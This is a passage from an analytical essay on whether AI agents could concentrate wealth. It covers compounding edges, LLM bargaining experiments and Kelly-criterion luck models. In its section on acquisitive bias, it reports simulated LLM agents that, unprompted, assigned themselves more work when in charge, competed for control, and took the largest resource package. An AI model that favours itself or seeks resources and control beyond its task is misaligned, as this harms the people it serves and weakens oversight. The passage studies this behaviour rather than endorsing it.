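The saving edge grows with the return. Trammell and Patel think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5%, and they use 100% in one illustration. The table shows an owner who starts with 0.01% of all capital, among rivals who save 80% of their returns, with one cycle a year and no wages.

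| Annual return | Edge if the owner saves 82% | Years to own half | Edge if the owner saves everything | Years to own half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10% | 9,580 | 0.96% | 960 |
| 20% | 0.34% | 2,680 | 3.4% | 270 |
| 100% | 1.1% | 830 | 11% | 87 |

At today's returns, a small difference in thrift takes longer than recorded history to matter, but at very high returns an owner who never spends could own half of everything within a century. This speed-up depends on the table's assumption that people spend a fixed fraction of their returns. If they instead spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, as the traders in Blume and Easley's example do, the return cancels out, and higher returns would not speed up concentration.

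Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes the assumption about returns. He finds it plausible that AI will raise the fraction of income that goes to capital. For that fraction to reach 100%, however, either workers must have no advantage left in any task, or capital must grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if, however much has accumulated, its return always stays above depreciation plus what savers require for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. Any lasting scarcity, such as scarce land, would eventually break this condition. Rapid progress might break it too, because the improvements that let machines replace workers also make last year's machines obsolete, and investors have to earn enough to cover that loss. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, against a common rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital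 in general. Albrecht thinks the fraction of income going to capital could climb to 60%, 70% or 80% and then stop.

This is a strong objection to the claim that labour income goes to zero. It is less relevant to who owns the capital, because Albrecht deliberately reduces inequality to the division between workers and owners. Even if returns fell back to a few percent, the wealth of owners with different saving habits would still diverge, but at the pace in the table's top row, leaving thousands of years for wages, taxes and spendthrift heirs to interrupt the process.

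In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the conclusion "is basic math" given the premises, but he rejects the premises. He doubts several that Trammell and Patel leave implicit: that people will keep holding most of the capital, that they can make sensible investment decisions in a world of minds far more capable than theirs, and that the law will keep protecting private property however much one person owns. If AI systems are allowed to own property, he expects the systems instructed to seek the best returns to earn them and end up with the capital.

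In the table, such a system belongs in the columns for an owner that saves everything, since it has no household to support. It does have to pay for its computing power, which lowers its return much as consumption would. As long as people own the agents, the owners also decide how much of the profit to withdraw. An AI agent's saving edge therefore depends largely on its owner's habits, and an owner who withdraws most of the profit each year would cancel it.

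### What better bargaining is worth

Researchers can measure better terms more directly by putting stronger and weaker AI models on opposite sides of the same deal. If a seller would accept $80 for something and a buyer would pay $100, the $20 difference is the *surplus*, and bargaining decides how they split it. Many experiments report the percentage of the surplus each side gets. Five extra percentage points of a $20 surplus are worth $1, or about 1% of the price.

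*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares supply-chain bargaining in ordinary language with bargaining limited to structured offers. Without free text, buyers' share of the surplus fell from 51.4% to 45.9% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, and from 53.9% to 50.2% for Gemini-3-Pro. Buyers running some of OpenAI's smaller models gained, and five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no detectable change. Changing the negotiation format can therefore shift the same model's result by several points, so an advantage in one marketplace may be absent in another.

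The gaps between leading models look smaller than that. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 captured 44–50% of the surplus as a buyer, depending on how much the item was worth to it, and Gemini-2.5-Pro captured 42–48%. Weaker models' results varied much more with the value of the item. In the $80 to $100 example, a two-point difference between the best two models would be worth about 0.4% of the price.

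For real goods, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and promised each $100 to spend. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without checking back with them. Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market was real, and the participants did not know which until the end, when they met and swapped the goods. It was an all-Opus market, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

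Opus agents did better on most measures. They completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents (p = 0.001). Across all 782 transactions, where the average price was $20.05, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences were statistically significant. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Having Opus as the seller also raised an item's chance of finding a buyer by roughly seven percentage points, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Anthropic notes that it did not control which deals took place, so the price effects may be overstated if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

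The size of this edge depends heavily on the stake it is measured against. Each participant took part in about 5.4 deals, so having an Opus agent instead of a Haiku agent was worth roughly $14 per person. That is an edge of 14% in a week on the $100 budget. But participants also put more than 500 items up for sale. If the unsold items were worth as much as the sold ones, the items come to around $145 per person, and including them in the stake lowers the edge to about 6%. Neither figure will compound, because people can't sell the same belongings again each week.

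The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which is compatible with chance. An edge lasts longer if the people on the losing side don't know about it, because they have no reason to switch to a better agent.

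An older experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found larger gaps for sellers than for buyers. Both accounts of the loop between wealth and capability rely on its result. Nine models bargained over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Every model bargained as both buyer and seller against every other, with five different budgets and at most 30 rounds.

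To measure the difference in money, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in 39 deals that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargained against itself, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. Compared with that price, weaker models paid 1–2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7–14% less when selling to it. The sample is small, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive houses probably dominate these averages. The weakest models were also far behind the strongest even in 2025, so the gaps are weak evidence about rivals that both use current models.

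The next table applies the formula for better terms to the price gains measured in these experiments, at two assumed levels of trade.

| Comparison | Price gain of the stronger agent | Edge if trade per cycle is 10% of capital | Edge if trade per cycle equals capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, buying | 1–2% | 0.1–0.2% | 1–2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, selling | 7–14% | 0.7–1.4% | 7–14% |
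| Anthropic, buying | 12% | 1.2% | 12% |
| Anthropic, selling | 13% | 1.3% | 13% |

With an edge of 7%, a merchant with 1% of a market would hold half of it after turning over its stock about 68 times. That would require its rivals to keep using the weak agent throughout, and its customers to keep buying whatever it stocked. The rivals could rent the better model, and would have good reason to once they saw their margins. A bargaining edge between agents that anyone can hire is therefore more likely to bring a large gain briefly than a small gain that lasts.

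Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers' agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, which works against the loop between wealth and capability. The agents tended to accept any offer within the budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Some weaker models revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. A rich owner who uses such an agent has a smaller edge than a poor one, at least until somebody fixes the fault.

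### Earning a profit

A price gain is only one part of a profit. Tests in which agents run a shop, trade securities or place bets come closer to measuring *e*, because they end with a balance that one can compare with the starting balance. Suppose two trading agents each start with $10,000, and after 100 trades one holds $10,600 and the other $10,500. The ratio of the two balances is 1.0095, which is an edge of slightly less than 0.01% per trade. (Whether a gap of this size reflects skill or luck is a separate problem.)

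The sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment resemble small shops, since each had the same products to sell and earned a total profit. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much. GPT-4o-mini made the most per sale but completed too few sales to earn the highest total profit. GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models closed many deals, but at thin margins.

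Calculating an edge from profits requires knowing the capital behind them. If DeepSeek-R1's profit were 5% of its capital per cycle, GPT-4.1's would be about 5.5%, giving it an edge of 0.5% over DeepSeek-R1 and about 5% over GPT-3.5. These figures change almost in proportion to the assumed 5%, which does not come from the experiment.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) simulated economies of six identical agents. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 units for each call to the underlying model. Agents could create energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three puzzles became available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could also talk, vote and give energy to one another. An agent that ran out of energy dropped out.

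In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Their 18,349 model calls and combined 791 days of survival cost about 3,840 units. Their income covered only about a quarter of this, and they lived on their starting balances until these ran out. They earned about 15 units per puzzle on average, so they were mostly solving the easiest ones. They failed for lack of skill, since the three daily puzzles together paid more than it cost to keep all six agents going, unless the agents made very many calls.

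Losses that reduce every agent's balance at the same rate leave their shares unchanged, just as common growth does. But this holds only while every agent has something left. Agents leave when their balances reach zero, and the one that lasts longest holds everything, even if its balance never grew. An agent with a small edge in a business that loses money may therefore gain a large share of a very small total.

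### Wanting more and getting more

Zhang and Shang's experiment also comes nearest to measuring an acquisitive bias itself. The agents held elections in 12 worlds. In half of them, the winner decided who got the day's puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the system handed out the puzzles at random. Nobody instructed the agents to favour themselves, but a measure of how much work the winner assigned to itself was 0.29 higher, on average, in the worlds where the winner chose. The difference was 0.43 in worlds running on GPT models and 0.15 in those running on DeepSeek. An index of inequality in work and energy was also 0.085 higher where the winner chose (p = 0.025).

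Agents that gave themselves work may only have been doing what the situation required, since running out of energy meant dropping out. To test this, Zhang and Shang ran four worlds in which energy was only a displayed number and running out had no consequences. Transfers between agents fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, but competition for control of the puzzles continued, with 89 contested elections and 36 promises of access to work. This is weak evidence of a pull towards control that doesn't depend on need, because there were only four worlds and language models are trained on a lot of text about people competing for office.

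However, agents in the 12 main worlds gave one another 135 units of energy, about 14% of everything they produced. Of the 34 transfers to agents too poor to pay the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. Some transfers were loans, but many look like plain help, which slows the giver's growth. An agent that gives away a seventh of its income has a smaller edge than one that doesn't, regardless of how it behaves in office.

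None of these experiments gives a number to use as *e*. The bargaining experiments measure price gains but not how much capital the agents would turn over or reinvest. Zhu and colleagues measure profit but not capital. Zhang and Shang measure how unequal the agents became, and their figure for self-assignment gives only the first half of the formula for choices. The other half is the value of an extra puzzle to the agent that took it, which was often zero because the agent couldn't solve it.

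The experiments help separate the bias from the skill. In the mixed markets of Project Deal, participants' instructions stayed the same while a random draw decided which model represented them. Opus agents therefore had no stronger orders to acquire than Haiku agents, but they got better prices, so skill gave them an edge without any extra bias toward acquiring.

Some participants asked Claude to bargain hard, and one told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found that such instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or the price buyers paid. Sellers with aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and the remainder was not significant. This suggests that wanting better terms gives little advantage without the skill to get them.

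The finding is uncertain. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but the p-value of 0.778 implies that the estimate could easily be off by several dollars in either direction. The data are compatible with aggressive buyers getting a discount of about $3 on a $20 item, which would be a very large edge for a business that traded often.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold for them in an experimental marketplace, and compared the results with direct bargaining between people. The agents' results, if anything, varied more than the people's. Who wrote an agent's instructions affected its results at least as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more. The economists call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a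 new source of inequality. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is somewhat in tension with theirs. The two results may be consistent if writing good instructions is a skill and telling an agent to be aggressive is a poor example of it.

A bias large enough to matter over thousands of cycles could also go unnoticed in tests of this size. A researcher would need to record nearly 10,000 choices by each of two agents to tell one that takes the resource-gaining option 52% of the time from one that takes it 50% of the time, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. Before their main experiment, Zhang and Shang ran one world without puzzles, in which elected leaders chose how large a package of resources to draw for the group. The leaders took the largest package seven times out of eight.

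## When luck outweighs a small edge

The cycle counts so far assume that an agent with a 1% edge gains about 1% on its rivals in every cycle. Most real advantages are less regular. A trader with a good forecasting method, for example, still loses on many trades. Such an agent has a slightly better chance of winning, and a 1% better chance produces much less than 1% growth per cycle.

### Betting on a slightly loaded coin

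*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched and every bet pays even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets all his capital each time and doubles it, so with one game a week his capital grows 100% a week.

Suppose instead that the wire's tips are right 50.5% of the time. Staking everything on each bet still gives the highest capital averaged over all possible outcomes, and that average grows by 1% per bet. But the gambler goes broke at the first wrong tip. After ten bets he has about one chance in 930 of holding 1,024 times his original stake, and otherwise he has nothing. The average comes entirely from these rare fortunes.

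To stay in the game, he has to stake only a fraction *x* of his capital. A win then multiplies his capital by 1 + *x* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *x*, so his average log growth per bet is

0.505 × ln(1 + *x*) + 0.495 × ln(1 − *x*) ≈ 0.01*x* − *x*² ÷ 2

The first term on the right is his average gain. The second is the growth he loses to ups and downs, since a win and a loss of the same size leave him slightly poorer (1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999). The total is highest when *x* is 0.01, the difference between his chances of winning and losing, so he should stake 1% of his capital each time. His average gain is then 0.0001 per bet, and the ups and downs reduce his log growth to half that, 0.00005.

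If an agent that bets like this starts with 0.01% of a market whose other members break even, it needs about 184,000 bets to hold half the market. With a guaranteed gain of 1% per cycle, it would need 926 cycles. In the table, the advantage is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

| Chance of winning | Advantage | Log growth per bet at the best stake | Bets to go from 0.01% to 50% | Cycles if the advantage were a certain gain |
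|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | 0.1% | 0.0000005 | 18.4 million | 9,215 |
| 50.5% | 1% | 0.00005 | 184,000 | 926 |
| 51% | 2% | 0.0002 | 46,000 | 465 |
| 53% | 6% | 0.0018 | 5,100 | 158 |

A gambler with a tenth of the advantage needs a hundred times as long, not ten times, to multiply his money by the same factor. This is because he earns a tenth as much on each dollar he stakes and can safely stake only a tenth as many dollars.

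The two bottom rows come from examples in Thorp's *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). A gambler who follows Kelly's rule with a 53% chance of winning each bet doubles his capital in about 385 bets. With a 51% chance, he needs about nine times as many. Thorp also cites proofs that, in the long run, the rule reaches a distant goal sooner, on average, than any other way of staking, and that a gambler who uses it eventually pulls ahead of anyone who stakes in an essentially different way. A different way of staking would therefore not shorten the 184,000 bets by much.

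The figure of 184,000 is only a midpoint, and results vary widely. By then, the agent's log odds have a standard deviation of about 4.3. About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average, so about a third of agents with exactly this skill would hold less than 1.3% of the market or more than 98.7%.

Staking too much is worse than staking too little. A gambler who stakes half the best amount still grows his capital at three quarters of the maximum rate, but if he stakes twice the best amount, the ups and downs cancel the gain. If he stakes 3% of his capital each time, he typically loses about 78% of it over 10,000 bets, even though every bet was in his favour. An agent with an acquisitive bias could easily stake too much, and the bias would then shrink its share.

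Ordinary investors can make the same mistake. *Mind the Gap* (Haghani, Rosenbluth and White, 2019) simulates families that each start with all their money in one stock, which is equally likely to gain 19.5% or lose 18.5% each month. The stock gains 0.5% a month on average, but a good month followed by a bad one loses 2.6%. A family that held only one stock for 100 years and had 600 good months and 600 bad ones would have almost nothing left. It would need 642 good months to break even, and fewer than one family in a hundred would get that many. Kelly's rule would put only 14% of the family's wealth into one such stock, but would allow the family to invest roughly all of it if it spread the money over eight.

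Fees also do more damage to an uncertain advantage than to a certain one. If the bookmaker keeps 1% of winnings, the gambler with a 50.5% chance loses about half of his advantage. He should then stake half as much, and he needs about 740,000 bets instead of 184,000. A 2% fee removes his advantage entirely.

### Many bets at once

These counts apply to bets made one after another. When an agent makes many independent bets at the same time, wins and losses partly cancel within each round, so it can stake more of its capital. With ten simultaneous bets, it can stake 1% on each and grow ten times as fast as with one. With 100, it stakes all its capital, and the average gain is 1% per round with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.01. The log growth per round is roughly ln(1.01) minus half the variance, or 0.00495.

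At 100 bets, the agent has staked all its capital and can stake more only by borrowing. But it can still reduce the remaining fluctuations by spreading the same capital over more, smaller bets.

| Independent bets per round | Stake on each | Log growth per round | Rounds to go from 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00005 | 184,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0005 | 18,400 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.00495 | 1,860 |
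| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.00945 | 975 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0099 | 930 |

With 10,000 bets per round, the agent does almost as well as if its 1% were certain, which is how a casino can rely on a small advantage over its customers. A human trader can't follow 10,000 separate deals at once, but an owner could run 10,000 copies of an AI agent. Over 930 rounds, the copies would make 9.3 million bets, about 50 times as many as the lone gambler needs. Each would have to be a new bet with the same small advantage, and few markets offer that many.

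The copies also have to share their winnings after every round. If each kept its own account and staked all of it, most would be broke within two rounds. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives a general model of this kind of sharing, in which partners, such as cells or herds, have resources that grow at an average rate μ with random ups and downs of standard deviation σ. In the long run, a partner on its own grows at μ − σ² ÷ 2. If *N* partners pool everything after each step and divide it equally, each grows at μ − σ² ÷ (2*N*).

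Suppose the average return μ is 5% per cycle and its standard deviation σ is 30%. A lone agent grows at only 0.5% per cycle. Two agents that pool their returns grow at 2.75%, and ten grow at 4.55%. The ten grow about 4 percentage points faster than the lone agent, although none of them is more skilled. A group of copies that pool their returns could therefore outgrow a lone rival who is somewhat more skilled.

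Peters and Adamou wanted to explain why cooperation evolves, for instance when single cells first joined together. In their model, a partner that stops pooling almost certainly falls behind in the long run, even though pooling leaves expected resources unchanged and the luckier partner could raise its own expected resources after each round by leaving. With σ at 30% for both, an agent gains even from pooling with a partner whose average growth is up to 4.5 percentage points lower. Copies with a single owner can't break up the pool by leaving after a lucky round, since the owner decides how to divide the money. Peters and Adamou assume that sharing uses up no resources, and they do not expect their model to work well where coordination uses up a lot.

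All of this assumes that the partners' results are independent. Peters and Adamou also consider a case where every pair of partners has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always win and lose together. The variance of the pooled result is then σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*), which never falls below ρσ² however many partners join. *N* copies therefore reduce the variance only as much as *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones would, and never more than 1 ÷ ρ would. The next table applies this to 10,000 copies that each win 50.5% of their bets.

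| Correlation between any two copies | Equivalent number of independent bets | Rounds to go from 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 930 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1,880 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18,400 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 92,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 184,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 means that two copies get the same result about 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Nobody would notice this by watching one pair, but it doubles the time the copies take to reach a large share. At a correlation of 0.1, the copies should together stake only about a tenth of their capital. If the owner assumes they are independent and stakes everything, the capital typically shrinks by 4–5% per round.

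Copies of one AI model share the same training, so copies that look at the same information will probably make many of the same mistakes. Giving them different work, such as pricing ship insurance and trading vegetables, would make them less likely to fail together, though a flaw in how the model handles probabilities could still affect them all. Bad luck that hits the copies and their rivals equally, such as a recession, doesn't change their relative shares, but mistakes that the copies share with each other and not with their rivals lower the copies' share.

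### How long before skill shows

Luck also makes it hard to find out who has an edge. After *N* cycles, an agent with an edge *e* is ahead by about *Ne* in log growth. Luck has meanwhile spread the results by σ × √*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's growth per cycle relative to its rivals. The average lead grows in proportion to *N* and the spread only in proportion to its square root, so skill wins eventually. The lead amounts to *z* standard deviations when

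*N* = *z*² × σ² ÷ *e*²

With an edge of 1% and a standard deviation of 30%, the expected lead takes 3,600 cycles to reach the usual threshold of about two standard deviations. Even then, half of the agents with this edge would fall short of the threshold. It would take about 7,100 cycles for four out of five of them to reach it.

Yet the typical agent with this edge goes from 0.01% to half the market in about 926 cycles, long before its results could prove it had an edge. Outcomes vary so widely, though, that about one in six such agents would hold less after 926 cycles than it started with.

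The two trading agents in the earlier example held $10,600 and $10,500 after 100 trades, a gap of under 1%. If a trade usually moves either balance by about 1%, luck alone would typically open a gap of about 14% over 100 trades, so a record this short is little evidence of which agent is more skilled. If the gap did reflect a steady difference in skill, it would take roughly 89,000 trades to distinguish that difference from luck.

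Some advantages show up sooner in the record of individual decisions than in total capital. After 40,000 bets, the gambler who wins 50.5% of the time has, on average, a win count two standard deviations above chance, but he still has about one chance in six of being poorer than when he started. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI agent has an edge should therefore examine its individual decisions where possible, as well as its final balance.

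Luck weakens arguments from selection. Arbel and his co-authors expect competition among AI-run companies to leave mostly the well-organised ones. But if those companies outgrow the others by 1% per cycle and results vary by 30%, the survivors will be mostly the lucky ones for thousands of cycles. Similarly, an owner who keeps and copies the best-performing agent each month would often be choosing one that was only lucky.

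### Fortunes without skill

In *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) simulated 100,000 entrepreneurs with the same starting capital and the same ability. Each year, every entrepreneur reinvests everything and draws a random return from the same distribution, so a good year doesn't make the next one more likely to be good. Wages don't affect wealth because the model assumes that people spend exactly what they earn from work.

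Chance alone is enough to concentrate wealth. Some entrepreneurs happen to have a run of good years, and compounding turns their gains into a fortune. In the main example, the richest 1% hold 40% of all wealth at about year 50 and 90% at about year 150. Given enough time, the share held by any top group, however small, approaches 100%.

The formula for the share of the top 1% after *t* years is

share = Φ(σ√*t* − 2.326)

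Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly returns, and Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. The top 1% of the curve begins at 2.326. The formula does not include the average return, so wealth concentrates at the same speed in a growing economy as in a shrinking one.

Fargione and colleagues mistakenly give the variance of returns as 0.3 in their published example. That value is the standard deviation, so the variance behind the 100-year figure is 0.09. If the variance were 0.3, the standard deviation would be about 0.55, and the formula would give the top 1% a share of 94% by year 50, with the climb from 40% to 90% taking only 29 years. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula gives 42% in year 50 and 91% in year 150, which fits their dates. The caption of another of their charts also gives the standard deviation as 0.3.

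The difference matters because the time is inversely proportional to the variance. At a standard deviation of 20%, the same climb takes about 218 years, and at 10% it takes about 870. A standard deviation of 30% is high for a diversified investor, but Fargione and colleagues justify large swings by noting that successful entrepreneurs often keep most of their wealth in their own company.

In this economy, an agent with a 1% edge and average luck would lose share of total wealth at first. At a standard deviation of 30%, total wealth grows about 4.5% a year faster than the typical entrepreneur's wealth, because a few lucky fortunes pull up the total. The agent's wealth grows 1% a year faster than the typical entrepreneur's but about 3.5% a year slower than the total. The agent would need roughly 17,000 years to overtake the luckiest of the 100,000 entrepreneurs. The earlier cycle counts leave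 out this effect because they combine all rivals into one steady block.

Fargione and colleagues tested whether more realistic assumptions would stop wealth from concentrating. Booms and recessions that affected everyone, modelled on the American stock market since 1871, made no difference. Splitting each estate between two heirs every 80 years made almost no difference. New arrivals with average wealth slowed concentration slightly, while poor new arrivals sped it up. Concentration also sped up when successful entrepreneurs were more likely to succeed again.

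As wealth concentrates, the economy depends on fewer independent businesses, so their good and bad luck averages out less and the economy's most likely growth rate falls.

The result that the average return doesn't matter is less robust. Vilks (2025), in *On the Role of Luck for the Concentration of Capital*, adds wages, inheritance and spending to the model, with richer families spending a smaller fraction of their wealth. After 200 years with an average return of 4%, the top 1% hold 55% of capital at a standard deviation of 20%, and 93% at 30%. The simpler formula gives 69% and 97%, so luck still accounts for most of the concentration. But the top 1% hold only 4% of capital when the average return is 1%, and 98% when it is 5%. Families save out of their wages, and when capital earns little, those savings keep the poorer families from falling far behind. The exact figures vary between simulations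 because a few families come to own so much, but that variation is too small to explain the gap between 4% and 98%.

Luck concentrates wealth only if people reinvest their gains. In *Inequality, mobility and the financial accumulation process*, Biondi and Righi (2019) gave 5,000 simulated people equal wealth and random returns with an average and a standard deviation of 5% per period. When people reinvested their gains, the Gini coefficient rose towards 1, its maximum. When they invested only the original sum each time, it fell towards 0, because returns then add up instead of multiplying, and good and bad luck average out. After 1,000 periods without reinvestment, someone one standard deviation luckier than average would have about 3% more than the average person. With reinvestment, that person would have about 4.5 times as much as the typical person.

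Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should make the bet with the highest average payoff, and he will almost certainly end up ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. Paying out gains therefore protects a market from domination through luck as well as through skill. Reinvesting them lets an edge compound, but it also gives luck its greatest effect.

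In Biondi and Righi's simulations, adding savings from wages changed little because capital earned an average of 5% per period and soon far exceeded any wage. These savings mattered more in Vilks's model, where returns were low. Biondi and Righi stopped inequality from rising further by taxing gains at 5% and sharing out the proceeds. Fargione and colleagues got a similar result by taxing the largest 0.1% of inherited fortunes, though the tax held inequality at a higher level when returns varied more.

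People who were in the richest 1% after 10 or 100 periods often fell out of it later, whereas those who were there after 3,000 periods tended to stay. By then the gaps between fortunes were too wide for an ordinary run of luck to close.

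## How long wealth has taken to concentrate among people

People have been reinvesting profits for centuries, so their fortunes give a baseline for how fast compounding works in practice. Suppose a family's fortune starts at a millionth of some total and outgrows that total by 3% a year. Its share takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.03), or about 234 years, to rise a thousandfold to a thousandth. That is nearly eight generations of 30 years. Using the earlier round figure of $500 trillion for the world's capital, the family starts with the equivalent of $500 million and ends with the equivalent of $500 billion. To get there by 2026, it would have had to start in 1792 and keep its 3% advantage through wars and heirs who managed the money badly.

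The next table gives the time for the same climb at other rates.

| Growth above the total, per year | Years from a millionth to a thousandth | Generations of 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 23 |
| 3% | 234 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 142 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 72 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 26 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.3 |

Someone who makes this climb within a 30-year career outgrows total wealth by about 26% a year. An edge of a few percent, compounded once a year, cannot produce a fortune of this size in one lifetime.

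### What a family has to earn

The 3% is what remains after the family spends, pays tax and divides the estate. Suppose the total grows by 4% a year and the family spends 2% of its fortune each year. Every 30 years the owner dies, the state takes 40%, and two heirs split the rest. The table adds these costs one at a time and gives the yearly return a single line of descendants needs.

| Costs included | Return needed to keep the same share | Return needed to outgrow the total by 3% |
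|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Spending | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| Spending and estate tax | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Spending, estate tax and division | 10.5% | 13.8% |

With all three costs, an heir who earns 10% a year, a return most investors would be pleased with, slowly loses share. An investor who earned 13.8% a year for a whole career would be well known, and the family needs nearly eight such investors in a row.

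Dividing estates costs about 2.3% a year here, more than either of the other items, but it is the easiest to avoid. If each heir marries someone equally rich, the couple has as much as the parents did. If the heirs leave the money in one pool and live off the income, the family's share doesn't fall when the number of owners doubles, although each owner's share does. Splitting estates hardly mattered in Fargione and colleagues' simulations, but a split every 80 years costs only about 0.9% a year.

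### How fast markets reward better investors

Even if nobody died or paid tax, wealth might still move towards the people who invest it best. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models an economy in which some investors know the average growth rate and others have it wrong. If they are otherwise alike, those who are wrong eventually lose everything, but when Yan chose realistic values for the model, the process was "excessively slow". According to a later summary in Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, an investor with mistaken beliefs takes hundreds of years to lose half of their share of wealth.

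Easley and Yang examine a different weakness, *loss aversion*, which is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In their model, one group of investors feels losses up to three times as strongly as gains, and the other feels both equally. Both groups can buy a safe bond or a stock whose dividends are equally likely to rise by 6% or fall by 2% each year. These values match twentieth-century data on consumption growth. In the main version, both groups spend 2% of their wealth each year, so they differ only in how they invest. Easley and Yang simulated 5,000 such economies for 1,000 years each, starting with the wealth split evenly.

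The loss-averse investors fall behind because they are reluctant to hold the stock. They start with a 50% share. On a typical path, they lose less than 30% of that share in the first 50 years, and their share is still above 25% after 100 years. Their odds therefore fall by a factor of less than three over the century, so the other group's edge is at most about 1.1% a year.

One reason it is so small is that investors in the model give up very little by avoiding the stock. In a version of the economy without loss-averse investors, the stock earns only 0.15 percentage points a year more than the bond, compared with about 6 points historically. If the premium were 6 points and annual volatility were 18%, a plausible figure for real shares, someone entirely in bonds would fall behind someone entirely in shares by about 4.4% a year in log growth, and an even split of wealth between them would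 become three to one in about 25 years. Easley and Yang write that their main results also hold in an extended model that reproduces the historical premium, but they do not report its figures, so the hundred-year result is best read as the speed in a calm market with one risky asset.

Investors can lose influence over prices faster than they lose wealth. In one of Easley and Yang's model economies, loss-averse investors start with 90% of the wealth, and their caution makes the premium on the stock about seven times what it would be without them. After 50 years, the multiple has fallen to 3.4. Once their share of wealth falls below a certain level, they stop buying the stock, and the other investors set its price.

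As in Blume and Easley's work, thrift can outweigh skill. When Easley and Yang made loss-averse investors slightly more patient, raising the weight they give to the following year by two percentage points, those investors ended up with nearly all the wealth. Yan similarly found that investors with mistaken beliefs can dominate a market if their preferences differ even slightly from those of better-informed investors. Keeping 98% of one's wealth each year instead of 96% adds about twice as much as the most that the better investors gained from their choice of assets. Economists use values for patience from 0.89 to 1.1, a range about ten times as wide as that two-point difference, so nobody can say which group would win in a real market.

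A bias can help a group gain share. Easley and Yang made two groups more cautious than Kelly's rule recommends. When they then gave one group an extra pleasure in gains equal to its extra pain at losses, it took more risk and gained share. That group valued winning money beyond what the money could buy, which is close to an acquisitive bias. The advantage depended on its rivals being too cautious, and when they already staked the amount Kelly's rule recommends, the same taste made the group lose share.

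### One mistake or many

*Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) calibrates a model in which an investor who is wrong about expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth and consumption in about 25 years. That gives a better-informed rival an edge of roughly 13% a year. The paper contrasts this with earlier studies of single-asset economies, in which mistaken investors do only modestly worse.

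The number of separate bets explains most of the gap. An investor who follows Kelly's rule stakes a fraction of their wealth equal to the expected gain (over the safe rate) divided by the variance. If the estimate of the gain is wrong by *d*, the stake is wrong by *d* ÷ σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly return, and the investor's log growth falls short of an accurate rival's by

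*d*² ÷ (2σ²)

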